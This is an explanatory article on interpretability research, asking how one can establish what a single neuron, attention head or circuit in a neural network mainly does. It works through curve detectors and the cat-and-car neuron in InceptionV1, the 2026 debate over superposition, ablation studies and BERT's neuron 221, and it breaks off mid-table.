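# Positive interpretability: can we establish what a neural network component mainly does?

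## What a component is, and what it takes to show what it mainly does

Positive interpretability is the attempt to establish the main function of one component of a trained neural network. A component may be a single neuron, a larger unit called an attention head, or a group of such units that work together. Training starts with random numbers, often billions of them, and adjusts them until the network predicts well. Any division of labour among the components develops during training and isn't designed by anyone, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a given component does.

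This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the task to reading a compiled computer program without its source code. The network's parameters correspond to the program's instructions, and its activations (the numbers it computes on a particular input) to the variables. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless until we know what x and y stand for, and a compiled program no longer contains the variables' names. A variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the rest of the program uses it, and by Olah's analogy, so does a neuron's. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field so that its explanations must be causal and falsifiable,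 which rules out any account of a neuron that no experiment could contradict.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds something back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores become the probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, it makes sense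 to pick out one term and ask what it contributes.

Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. At position i, a head adds

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · M · xⱼ

to the stream, where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight the head places on that position, and M is a fixed matrix that picks out what to copy and in what form to write it. In language models j runs only over the current and earlier positions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the two halves are separable: one set of parameters determines where the head attends, another determines what it moves from there. An account of a head therefore has to cover both. "It attends to the previous name" leaves open whether the head then makes that name more likely or less likely.

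The MLP layers ("multilayer perceptron", an old name for a plain neural network) sit between the attention layers, and their hidden units are the neurons. A neuron works on one position at a time. It computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector, multiplied by that number, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) call a neuron a context-gated steering vector. A steering vector is one that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. In a neuron, the context determines how much of the fixed vector is added.

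In older models the activation depends on one comparison between the stream and an input vector. Most recent models use gated neurons, which make two. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the common SwiGLU form. The neuron has a gate vector g, an input vector u and an output vector w, and if x is the normalised residual stream, it adds

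Swish(g · x) × (u · x) × w

The dot products measure how far x points along g and along u. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost nothing, so it acts as a switch. Suppose g · x is 3. If u · x is 2, the activation comes to about 5.7. If u · x is −2, it comes to about −5.7, and the neuron now subtracts w from the stream where before it added it. If g · x is −5, the activation stays below 0.1 in size in either case. (The switch leaks a little. Swish dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs, and Gerstner and Schütze found neurons for which this dip matters.)

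A gated neuron has two poles, one for each sign of its activation. The contexts that make the activation strongly positive may have nothing obvious in common with those that make it strongly negative, so some studies count the poles separately.

A circuit is a set of connected heads and neurons that carry out one task together. They are connected through the residual stream, where one unit writes a vector and a later unit reads along a direction that overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues show that one can compute the strength of a connection from the parameters alone, by multiplying the earlier layer's output weights with the later layer's input weights. Neurons, heads and circuits are all components, meaning parts to which one might attribute a function.

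Neurons have a special standing among the directions in a network's activation space because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating their activations would change the model's behavior. A single coordinate of the residual stream has no such standing, because one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, and the model would behave exactly as before. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call the neurons a privileged basis. They treat having such a basis as the minimum condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but add that it doesn't guarantee the neuron will be.

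### The positive claim and the exclusive claim

A positive claim holds that a component does X, or mainly does X. An exclusive claim holds that it does nothing besides X.

The claim that a component does only X is easy to confuse with the claim that it mainly does X, but the two need quite different evidence. The exclusive claim covers every possible input, so one good counterexample refutes it and no finite sample can fully establish it. The claim about a main function concerns X's share of the component's effect. It survives any number of counterexamples if their total effect is small, but it fails if X accounts for only a minor part of the component's effect, even when every example examined so far fits X.

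This difference is central to a dispute that began in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that networks are far more legible than the field had believed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) attributes to the essay a count in which about 90% of neuron poles have one main job. That is a positive claim on a very large scale, and finding a second job for some of those poles would not refute it. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes the same kind of claim. It reports that most neurons have either a single computational role or one role that far outweighs the rest, and it accepts that some neurons have several.

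The word "function" is ambiguous. For the philosopher Robert Cummins, a part's function is its causal role, meaning what it contributes to some capacity of the system that contains it. Larry Wright and Ruth Millikan tie function to history. On accounts like theirs, a part's function is the effect that explains why the part is there, which in biology is usually the effect that natural selection favoured. For example, a heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, but the noise also has a causal role if we are interested in the body's capacity to give a doctor information through a stethoscope.

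Trained networks have something like a selection history. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces prediction error, so one could define a component's function as the effect by which it reduced that error and so stayed in the network. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, starts from this idea, with circuits as the units of selection, but comes to think that it skips the hard part, which is saying what counts as a circuit.

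What interpretability researchers usually measure is causal role. They take the finished network, interfere with a component and record what changes. To show what training favoured they would need saved copies of the network from different stages, and some evidence that this effect and no other shaped the weights. An effect that lowers the error today probably lowered it during training as well, but "probably" is as far as the finished network can take anyone. Causal role has a drawback of its own: it is relative to a capacity, and the researcher chooses the capacity. A head can be vital to one task and nearly idle on ordinary text. So a main function is best defined as the role that accounts for most of a component's effect on the network's output over a stated range of inputs. Anyone who claims to have found one owes an answer to four questions:

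- What makes the component active?
- What does its activity change?
- How much of its behaviour does the description cover?
- Over which inputs does this hold?

A component's effect may not resemble its trigger. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a neuron that might detect Ireland and write something closer to Dublin. The label "mentions of Ireland" would describe its trigger correctly but leave out its effect. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) renew the case for interpreting neurons, largely by judging each neuron by what it contributes as well as by what makes it fire. Tigges and colleagues go further and treat similarity among the triggering texts as secondary, because whether those texts share "one concept" depends on how the concept is defined. For example, a neuron that fires on fevers, ovens and weather reports may seem to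 respond to unrelated things, but all three involve temperature.

Coverage is a share of some total, which could be the occasions on which the component is active, its summed activation, or its effect on the output, and the choice can change the figure a great deal. Tigges and colleagues report that a judge model using their descriptions can tell passages that make a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's activations token by token, and found that the simulated values recovered 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the real ones. Both results are respectable, but the 95% alone would give too favourable a picture. For a circuit, the corresponding measure is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the full model's behaviour.

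The range of inputs includes both the kind of text and the strength of the activation. A label that fits English news may fail on computer code, and the 73% holds only for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Without this finding, the restriction would look like picking the easy cases.

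### The basic tools

The oldest way to label a neuron is to look at its top-activating examples. The researcher runs the network over a large collection of texts or images, ranks them by how strongly the neuron responded, and looks for what the top few dozen have in common. Nowadays a language model often does this last step. The method helps show what activates the neuron, but not what effects the neuron has, and it covers only the strongest activations. The top twenty passages out of a million can all share a feature that the thousands of passages with weaker activations do not all share. The result can also depend on the collection used. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the data set, and they list this among the findings that drove researchers away from neurons. For a gated neuron, the researcher has to look at both ends of the ranking.

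The logit lens reads a neuron's output weights as tokens. It multiplies the neuron's output vector w by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. When the neuron's activation is positive, it makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely and the lowest-scoring tokens less likely. A negative activation does the reverse. This partly shows what the neuron's activity changes, and it requires no text. It leaves out effects that pass through later layers on the way to the output, which may be nearly all of the effects of a neuron early in the network. Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with a different method, the J-lens.

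Weights can also show how a neuron's trigger relates to its effect. Gerstner and Schütze measured the angle between what a neuron reads and what it writes in 12 models. Some neurons detect a direction and add more of it, which they call enrichment, while others detect a direction and remove it, which they call depletion. The gate makes subtler behavior possible. For example, a neuron can strengthen "review" as a guess for the next token only if the context calls for a verb. Enrichment dominates in the early and middle layers of all 12 models, and later layers tend towards depletion. This method helps distinguish broad types of neuron, but the weights alone don't show how often a given neuron fires in practice or how much depends on it.

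Ablation tests whether a component matters. The researcher replaces its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, runs the network again, and measures how much worse the predictions get. The usual measure is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If a neuron's activation is usually around 2, setting it to zero removes a constant that later layers may rely on, and some of the resulting damage has nothing to do with the neuron's response to particular inputs. Replacing the activation with its average avoids this. Ablation gives evidence about what a component's activity changes, and breaking the damage down by type of input also gives a measure of coverage. However, other components may compensate for the missing one, in which case the damage understates what the component normally does.

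Activation patching is more pointed. It takes two runs of the network on prompts that differ in one respect, say "Dublin is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of". The researcher copies one component's activation from the Dublin run into the Paris run and checks whether "Ireland" gains on "France". If d is the difference between the two logits, a common score is

(d after patching − d in the Paris run) ÷ (d in the Dublin run − d in the Paris run)

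which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it carried the whole difference across. A refinement called path patching does the same for a single connection between components. Patching shows what a component's activity causes, for the contrast built into the prompts. It is blind to whatever the prompts share. A neuron that registers "a country comes next" could be indispensable to both answers and would still score close to zero, because its activation is about the same in both runs.

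### A worked example

A hypothetical neuron fires on 200 of 10,000 passages of text. Someone has labelled it "legal disputes", and 150 passages fit the label.

| | Neuron fires | Neuron silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label fits | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Label does not fit | 80 | 9,770 | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The neuron fires on 120 of the 150 passages that fit the label, a precision of 80%. The label fits 120 of the 200 passages on which the neuron fires, a recall of 60%. Accuracy over all passages is misleading here because the neuron fires so rarely. The label is right on 98.9% of passages, but a label predicting that the neuron never fires would be right on 98%.

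This label is mediocre if judged by recall alone. But suppose the researcher ablates the neuron, adds up the damage passage by passage, and finds that 95% of it falls on the 120 passages about legal disputes where the neuron fires. The other 80 firings account for the remaining 5%, so the average damage per firing is almost 13 times as high on the legal passages as on the others. The label gives the neuron's main function on these passages even though it misses 40% of the firings, so the positive claim holds and the exclusive claim is false.

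The verdict would change if the table were the same but the 120 passages accounted for only 30% of the ablation damage. "Legal disputes" would then describe a frequent trigger of the neuron, but not what it mainly does. Precision and recall can't distinguish the two cases. Both verdicts apply only to these 10,000 passages, and a collection drawn from chat logs or source code might lead to a different one.

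### Polysemanticity and superposition

A component is polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known case is a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The definition includes "apparently" because polysemanticity is identified by observation, and an observer may have missed what the things have in common.

Superposition is a hypothesis about why one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. It holds that a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is roughly a meaningful property of the input, such as a curve in an image or the topic of a sentence. The features lie along directions that are nearly at right angles, so each one interferes slightly with the others. This interference is tolerable when features are rare, because they seldom occur together. If two independent features are each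 present in 1% of inputs, both are present in only one input out of 10,000.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that this can happen in networks small enough to inspect completely. They had a network compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. Given five features that were usually present and two dimensions to store them in, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more than two and used the nonlinear step at the end to filter out the small resulting errors. The data were synthetic, and the researchers said it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

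Polysemantic neurons can exist without superposition. For example, if one neuron's activation is the sum of two features and another's is their difference, both neurons respond to both features. Yet there are no more features than neurons, and half the sum of the two activations is exactly the first feature. So a count of polysemantic neurons doesn't measure superposition. Superposition also doesn't rule out a main function. A neuron might respond to forty features, most of them faintly, while one accounts for nearly all of its effect on the output.

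Still, many researchers took superposition as a reason to stop studying neurons directly and turned to sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to approximate the activations of the first as sums of a few features, drawn from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature has one clear meaning even where the neurons do not. But they are then studying an approximation of the network, so they have to deal with its errors and omissions as well as the difficulty of interpreting the features.

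By 2026 the case for that detour had weakened. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they traced circuits directly through the neurons. Sparsity alone doesn't show that a neuron has a main function, since a model could use only a few neurons at a time and each could still do several jobs. Cammarata challenges the original evidence, arguing that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image classifier used in much of the early work. On this view, flaws in the architecture caused the muddle in its late layers, and weak tools for looking at them made it worse.

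## Image classifier neurons: the curve detectors and the cat-and-car neuron

Much of the early research on what neurons do was about a single network, InceptionV1, which Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet data set. It is a convolutional network, meaning that each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, and a function called ReLU sets any negative total to zero. Researchers name the neurons by layer and number. Neuron 3b:379, in an early layer, detects curves, and few neurons have stronger evidence for their label. Neuron 4e:55, several layers later, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years it was researchers' favourite example of a neuron without a main function.

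### The curve detectors

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines ten neurons in layer 3b. Each responds most to curves facing one direction, and together they cover most directions. The paper separates several claims that people often treat as one when they call a neuron a curve detector. One is that the neuron fires because of curves themselves, rather than something that often accompanies them. Another is that it responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. A further claim, which the paper calls purity, is that the neuron has no meaningful second function. Purity is the hardest of these to establish because it requires ruling out every other meaningful function.

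The researchers began with feature visualization, in which a program starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise a neuron's activation, until the image excites the neuron far more than any ordinary photograph would. For the curve neurons, the result was always a curve, even when the researchers rewarded the program for producing varied images. Because the program adds only what raises the activation, this is evidence that curves cause these neurons to fire. But it covers only very strong activations, and a neuron could behave quite differently when it fires weakly.

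To see how 3b:379 behaves on ordinary photographs, Cammarata labelled more than 800 pieces of ImageNet images by hand, without seeing the activations. The labels were "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve", the last for curves more than 45 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. When the neuron fired strongly, the image nearly always contained a suitable curve. But 3b:379 fires in only about 11% of cases, usually weakly, and the labels were much more mixed when it fired weakly.

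If every firing counted equally, the weak ones would outweigh the strong ones. The researchers instead weighted each firing by its strength, so that one response of 1,000 counts as much as twenty responses of 50. On this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activation, a modest majority. The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. They had some evidence for this. A neuron's value before the ReLU is a sum of inputs times weights, so they could trace exactly which parts of the previous layer had contributed to it, and the tracing revealed faint curves in many images labelled "unrelated". Cammarata had looked at so many curves by then that after-images made the faint ones hard to judge.

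The same tracing showed that the curves in the images drove 3b:379, even though many of the photographs that excite it most are of clocks. This addressed the worry that it might be a clock detector.

In two further tests, the researchers varied the curve itself. They first rotated photographs that excited one neuron. As that neuron's response faded, the response of the neuron for the neighbouring orientation grew. They also drew artificial curves. The best of these excited the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the data set, and colour and filling made little difference. Drawn angles produced weaker responses, which grew as the researchers rounded off the corner. This counts against the idea that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. The drawings also exposed a weakness, as barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation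 by several standard deviations.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an overview of the same project, adds evidence from the weights. A curve detector in 3b takes much of its input from simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. The positive weights from a simple detector lie along the arc of a curve, so the neuron in effect responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. The weights from simple detectors for the opposite orientation are negative. Neurons in the next layer that take input from the curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights of a second cause of firing, but they said they did not understand the role of many small weights, and they didn't rule out a rare second trigger.

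The follow-up article, *Curve Circuits* (2021), describes an artificial replacement for the curve detectors. The researchers set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers with a small Python program instead of training them, building up from simple lines to curves. When shown drawn curves of many radii and orientations, the artificial neurons gave responses that approximated those of the trained ones.

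Rebuilding a component is stronger evidence than labelling it because a label like "detects curves" leaves readers to fill in the details, and they will do so charitably. The label doesn't predict how the neuron will respond to a corner, a very flat arc or a curve 30 degrees off the neuron's preferred orientation. Weights written by hand determine a response in every such case, including those nobody thought of, so mistakes show up as mismatches with the original neuron. A successful copy still proves only that the proposed algorithm is sufficient. Another algorithm might give the same responses, although this is less likely here because the researchers took their design from the trained weights. A match on drawn curves is also weak evidence against a rare second function that only certain photographs would trigger.

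Later work has not overturned the label, but it has raised doubts about whether the single neuron is the right unit. The ten neurons do not cover every orientation, which the 2020 study partly explained by pointing to other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found further curve detectors that fill gaps in the coverage, along with evidence that some neurons previously thought uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses a variant of the sparse autoencoder whose basic unit is a block of several dimensions instead of one, and finds that a single block covers every orientation as one continuous structure. On that account, each curve neuron covers part of the range of one variable, the curve's angle, which the network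 represents across the whole family. "3b:379 mainly detects curves of this orientation" remains true, but it describes only one part of that range.

### Cats, cars and dogs

Neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces, car fronts and cat legs, though accounts of it usually leave out the legs. Olah and colleagues considered whether these triggers had something in common and rejected the idea, because feature visualization produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They saw such neurons as a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If two neurons with five meanings each are connected, the weight between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

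A polysemantic neuron alone doesn't prove superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways such a neuron can arise. Further evidence for superposition came from a circuit in the same network. In layer 4c, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars by responding to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. They expected another car detector in the next layer, but the car signal went to a number of neurons that seemed mainly to detect dogs.

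This was persuasive because the network already had a clean car neuron before it apparently mixed the car signal with other things. Difficulty separating cars from dogs therefore couldn't explain the mixture. Olah and colleagues proposed that mixing signals saves neurons, and called this superposition. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different feature of dogs and also to cars. If only one is active, the image probably contains a dog. If all three are active, it probably contains a car, and a later neuron can recover the car signal by responding to the combination. The three neurons then represent four features, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

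The cat-and-car neuron vividly illustrated the problem, and the car circuit seemed to show a network creating it for a reason. Later papers on language models cited the cat-and-car neuron to explain why neurons were the wrong thing to study. According to Cammarata, however, the car circuit was the only one of its kind that the project showed, and the only one Cammarata ever saw.

### The rereading of 2026

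In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdrew both interpretations. The essay presents itself as a working hypothesis, and it attracted a good deal of press in China. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, Cammarata now holds that 4e:55 detects a V shape. The pointed face of a fox excites it, and so do jets of flame and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. Round things such as balls, wheels and round faces push it the other way. (In a ReLU network the later layers never see how far below zero a neuron's total falls, so the round shapes can tell researchers what the neuron is tuned to, but their effect in the network is only to keep it silent.)

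So the neuron responds to the kind of shared feature that *Zoom In* had ruled out. Cammarata blames feature visualization, the tool used to make the images, which generates whatever produces the highest possible activation. ImageNet contains a very large number of cats and dogs, with strong and distinctive features, and the program added whiskers and fur to its images because they raised the activation a bit further. People who saw the images then thought the whiskers were what the neuron mainly detected. Cammarata's team changed the settings to keep the program close to the patterns of activation that real photographs produce. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) adds that Cammarata went back to the photographs that excite the neuron and to its connections with earlier and later neurons.

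If this is right, the 2020 argument from causes was sound but proved less than it seemed to. A synthetic image can show that whiskers do raise the activation of 4e:55, but it can't show what share of the neuron's activity on ordinary photographs comes from whiskers. A claim about the neuron's main function depends on that share.

*Curve Detectors* already contained a small warning of this kind. Neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with confusing extra responses at two other angles. The photographs that activated it turned out to show the tops of cups and pans, seen from an angle, so its responses at all three angles were part of detecting that one shape.

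Cammarata's team reinterpreted the car circuit by tracing signals through it and ablating parts of it, with AI agents doing much of the work. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides, such as a dog looking into the lens or a car seen head-on. Feature visualization had produced images of dogs because the data set has many more dogs than cars, and once the program had started towards a dog, it couldn't change direction. The signal for "facing forward" then goes to later circuits for cars and for dogs.

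Cammarata's most important finding about this circuit is that no later neuron detects the combination. In the example of the three dog neurons, the car is stored only if something downstream responds differently when all three are active than when only one is. Otherwise, a shared property like pose is the simpler explanation for the car signal in the dog neurons. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the right form.

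The V-shape claim has less evidence behind it than the claim about curves, but the curve studies make it fairly clear which tests would bring it up to the same standard. One could draw plain Vs at many widths and orientations, without fur or metal, and see whether they excite the neuron as strongly as cats do. One could also round off the Vs, as the earlier team rounded off its angles. Having someone label a few hundred photographs without seeing the activations would give a figure comparable to the 55%. The cat legs need explaining too. Two legs can form a V, but "V shape" is such a loose description that someone looking for one could find it in many photographs, including many that don't activate the neuron.

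The rereading removes two famous examples, the best-known evidence that superposition had occurred in a real image classifier, but it does not refute superposition. The toy networks of Elhage, Hume and colleagues still show that superposition can occur, and DeepTech深科技 makes the same point about the earlier theoretical and experimental work in general.

### Retraining the network

Cammarata's case also rests on a whole layer of neurons. When the original team studied the last layer of InceptionV1, they found almost no neurons they could interpret. 高 gives the usual estimate as about 5%. Cammarata retrained the network with modern changes to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. DeepTech深科技 identifies the modern design as ConvNeXt, which has residual connections. These let a signal skip past a layer,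 much as the residual stream does in a transformer. In InceptionV1 a signal can get past a layer only through its neurons, so a late layer has to carry everything that later layers will need. Cammarata writes that the late layers "overflow". InceptionV1's age may also matter. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* notes that the network predates batch normalization and the Adam optimizer, which make training more stable, and that even its first layer is messy.

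The jump from 5% to 99% is a little less dramatic than it looks, because the researchers' tools improved along with the network. The new tools reportedly also make considerably more of the original InceptionV1 readable. Measuring how much each change contributed would require testing both the old and new tools on both networks, judged by the same standard. ConvNeXt also differs from InceptionV1 in several ways, so the comparison can't establish that residual connections caused the improvement. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that any network of this size must have muddled late layers because it runs out of neurons, since the new network has no more capacity than the old one.

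Cammarata tested the effect of capacity more directly by training versions of the modern network across a 300-fold range of sizes. All were broadly interpretable. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds. If lack of capacity forced unrelated things into the same neuron, the small networks should have had more neurons like 4e:55 in the older network, but Cammarata says they didn't.

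In a harsher experiment, Cammarata cut layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained InceptionV1 from scratch. The layer suited this test because all signals must pass through it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for particular angles, and two others together covered the various kinds of circle.

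This is weaker evidence against superposition than it may appear. In the toy networks, superposition appeared only when features were rare. Curves and circles appear in a large share of photographs, so even someone who believes in superposition might have expected ten broad, sensible neurons at this depth. Rare and specific features, such as one breed of dog or one model of car, belong to the late layers, so the experiment with the 300-fold range is more informative. It would also help to know how much accuracy the squeezed network lost, because if it stopped representing most features, it would have none left to overlap.

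高 also reports that features from sparse autoencoders responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. If this holds generally, autoencoders would create some of the mixtures they are meant to separate. The curve studies suggest a different problem. *Structuring Sparsity* finds that the autoencoder's curve features each cover a narrow range of orientations, and argues that they split the structure into too many pieces.

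### Recursive generalization

Even in modern networks, some neurons respond to things that have nothing obvious in common. Cammarata explains most of these by recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new triggers one at a time, each related to one it already had. The main example is a language model neuron that first responded to the letters "iy", then also to the abbreviation "diy", which contains those letters, and eventually to "do it yourself", which shares the abbreviation's meaning but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would call it polysemantic.

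In the essay's visual example, a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers might spread to other yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and eventually broccoli. Cammarata traces the idea to an earlier source, a little-noticed part of a 2021 article on neurons in a network trained on both images and text. Cammarata had not watched neurons develop during training at that time, but has since done so and reports that the pattern holds everywhere it has been possible to look. In a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, even the neurons that were hardest to interpret were spreading to reasonably related things.

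Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which things share a neuron. Under superposition, the things mainly need to occur together rarely, so dogs could share a neuron with cars as easily as with teapots. Under recursive generalization, there should be a link from each trigger to the next. Rapeseed and broccoli are in fact botanical relatives, but an imaginative researcher could find a link between almost any pair. The order in which a neuron acquires its triggers is a much better test. If recursive generalization is right, saved copies of the language model from early in training should contain a neuron that responds to "iy" but not yet to "do it yourself", and no copy should contain one that responded to the phrase first.

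A coherent history also doesn't guarantee a main function. If the letters "iy" account for 90% of the neuron's effect on the output, the neuron has a main function and two offshoots. If the letters, the abbreviation and the phrase each account for a third, it has three related functions. Cammarata's later estimate for language-model neurons depends partly on where one draws the line between these cases.

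### Does the network need its readable neurons?

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives the usual reason for expecting neurons to be meaningful, that each layer takes the previous layer's neurons as its inputs. But a readable neuron might still contribute very little. Several studies of image classifiers tested this by deleting neurons or discouraging readable ones from forming, and at first sight their results conflict.

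Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, measured how selective each neuron was for one class of image. If m is the neuron's average activation on its favourite class and r its average on all the others, its selectivity is

(m − r) ÷ (m + r)

A neuron's selectivity score is 0.8 if its activation averages 9 on the class it responds to most and 1 on the others, and 0 if it responds equally to every class. The researchers deleted neurons from a small network trained on handwritten digits, a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Neurons' selectivity was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the networks lost. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. Deletions damaged these networks more easily than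 networks that had learned something general.

Deletion shows what a trained network relies on, but not whether the network had to develop that way. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity, with a single number setting its direction and strength. Penalising selectivity raised the test accuracy of an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet by more than 2%. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they could cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without reducing accuracy, and bring it almost to zero with a drop in accuracy of about 2%. Encouraging selectivity made every network they tried less accurate.

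Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, seem to have found the opposite. They studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and ranked the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on a particular scene. For ski resorts, the top four neurons detected snow, mountains, trees and houses. On a balanced yes-or-no test for ski resorts, where guessing gives 50%, removing these four cut accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%. When the researchers kept only those 20 and removed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%.

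The studies disagree mostly because they measured damage differently. After Bau and colleagues removed the top 20 neurons for ski resorts, the network could barely recognise a ski resort, yet its accuracy over all 365 scene classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. If all classes are equally common, getting every image in one class wrong can lower overall accuracy by at most about 0.27 percentage points. Morcos and colleagues measured overall accuracy, so a neuron vital to one class would look nearly useless.

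Class selectivity also differs from readability. Neuron 3b:379 is about as well understood as any, but it would score low on a selectivity index built around ImageNet's categories, because curves occur in clocks, cups, wheels and much else. The snow neuron helps the network recognise ski resorts, and presumably glaciers and igloos. Bau and colleagues found that the neurons that mattered to many classes tended to be those that best matched a recognisable visual concept. Penalising selectivity could therefore remove neurons devoted to a single class while leaving many readable ones.

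The training experiment establishes that a network can do without class-selective neurons if it learns without them from the start, but a network that already has them might still need them. The relevant evidence for a positive claim about an existing neuron is the kind Bau and colleagues collected, by removing the neuron and measuring how much worse the network does on the inputs that the proposed function concerns.

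## Labels taken from text: BERT's neuron 221 and the neurons of GPT-2 XL

Researchers usually label neurons in language models from top-activating examples of real text, not from synthetic images like those that may have misled people about neuron 4e:55. But someone still has to choose the collection of text, and a 2021 study of the language model BERT showed how much that choice can matter.

### BERT's neuron 221

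BERT is a transformer from 2018 that takes in a whole sentence and produces a vector for each token. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran 624,712 sentences from four data sets through it. They represented each sentence by one 768-coordinate vector from the last layer and called each coordinate a neuron. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not MLP neurons, so there was less reason to expect each one to have its own meaning.

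On 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most strongly to questions about what songs mean, including "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. It looked like a detector of song titles. On 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top sentences all opened with a date. One described an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940, and another described Everton football club discussing a new stadium in June 2006. On 198,085 sentences from novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have labelled the neuron with some confidence.

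To find out how common this was, the researchers made lists of ten sentences. Each list held the top sentences for a randomly chosen neuron, the top sentences for a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 coordinates), or sentences picked at random. Two annotators read each list and looked for a shared property, such as a topic, a phrase or a similar length. They knew which data set the sentences came from, but not whether the list was random.

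| Source of the ten sentences | Lists | Both annotators found a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's ranking | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) |
| Top of a random direction's ranking | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) |
| Random choice | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) |

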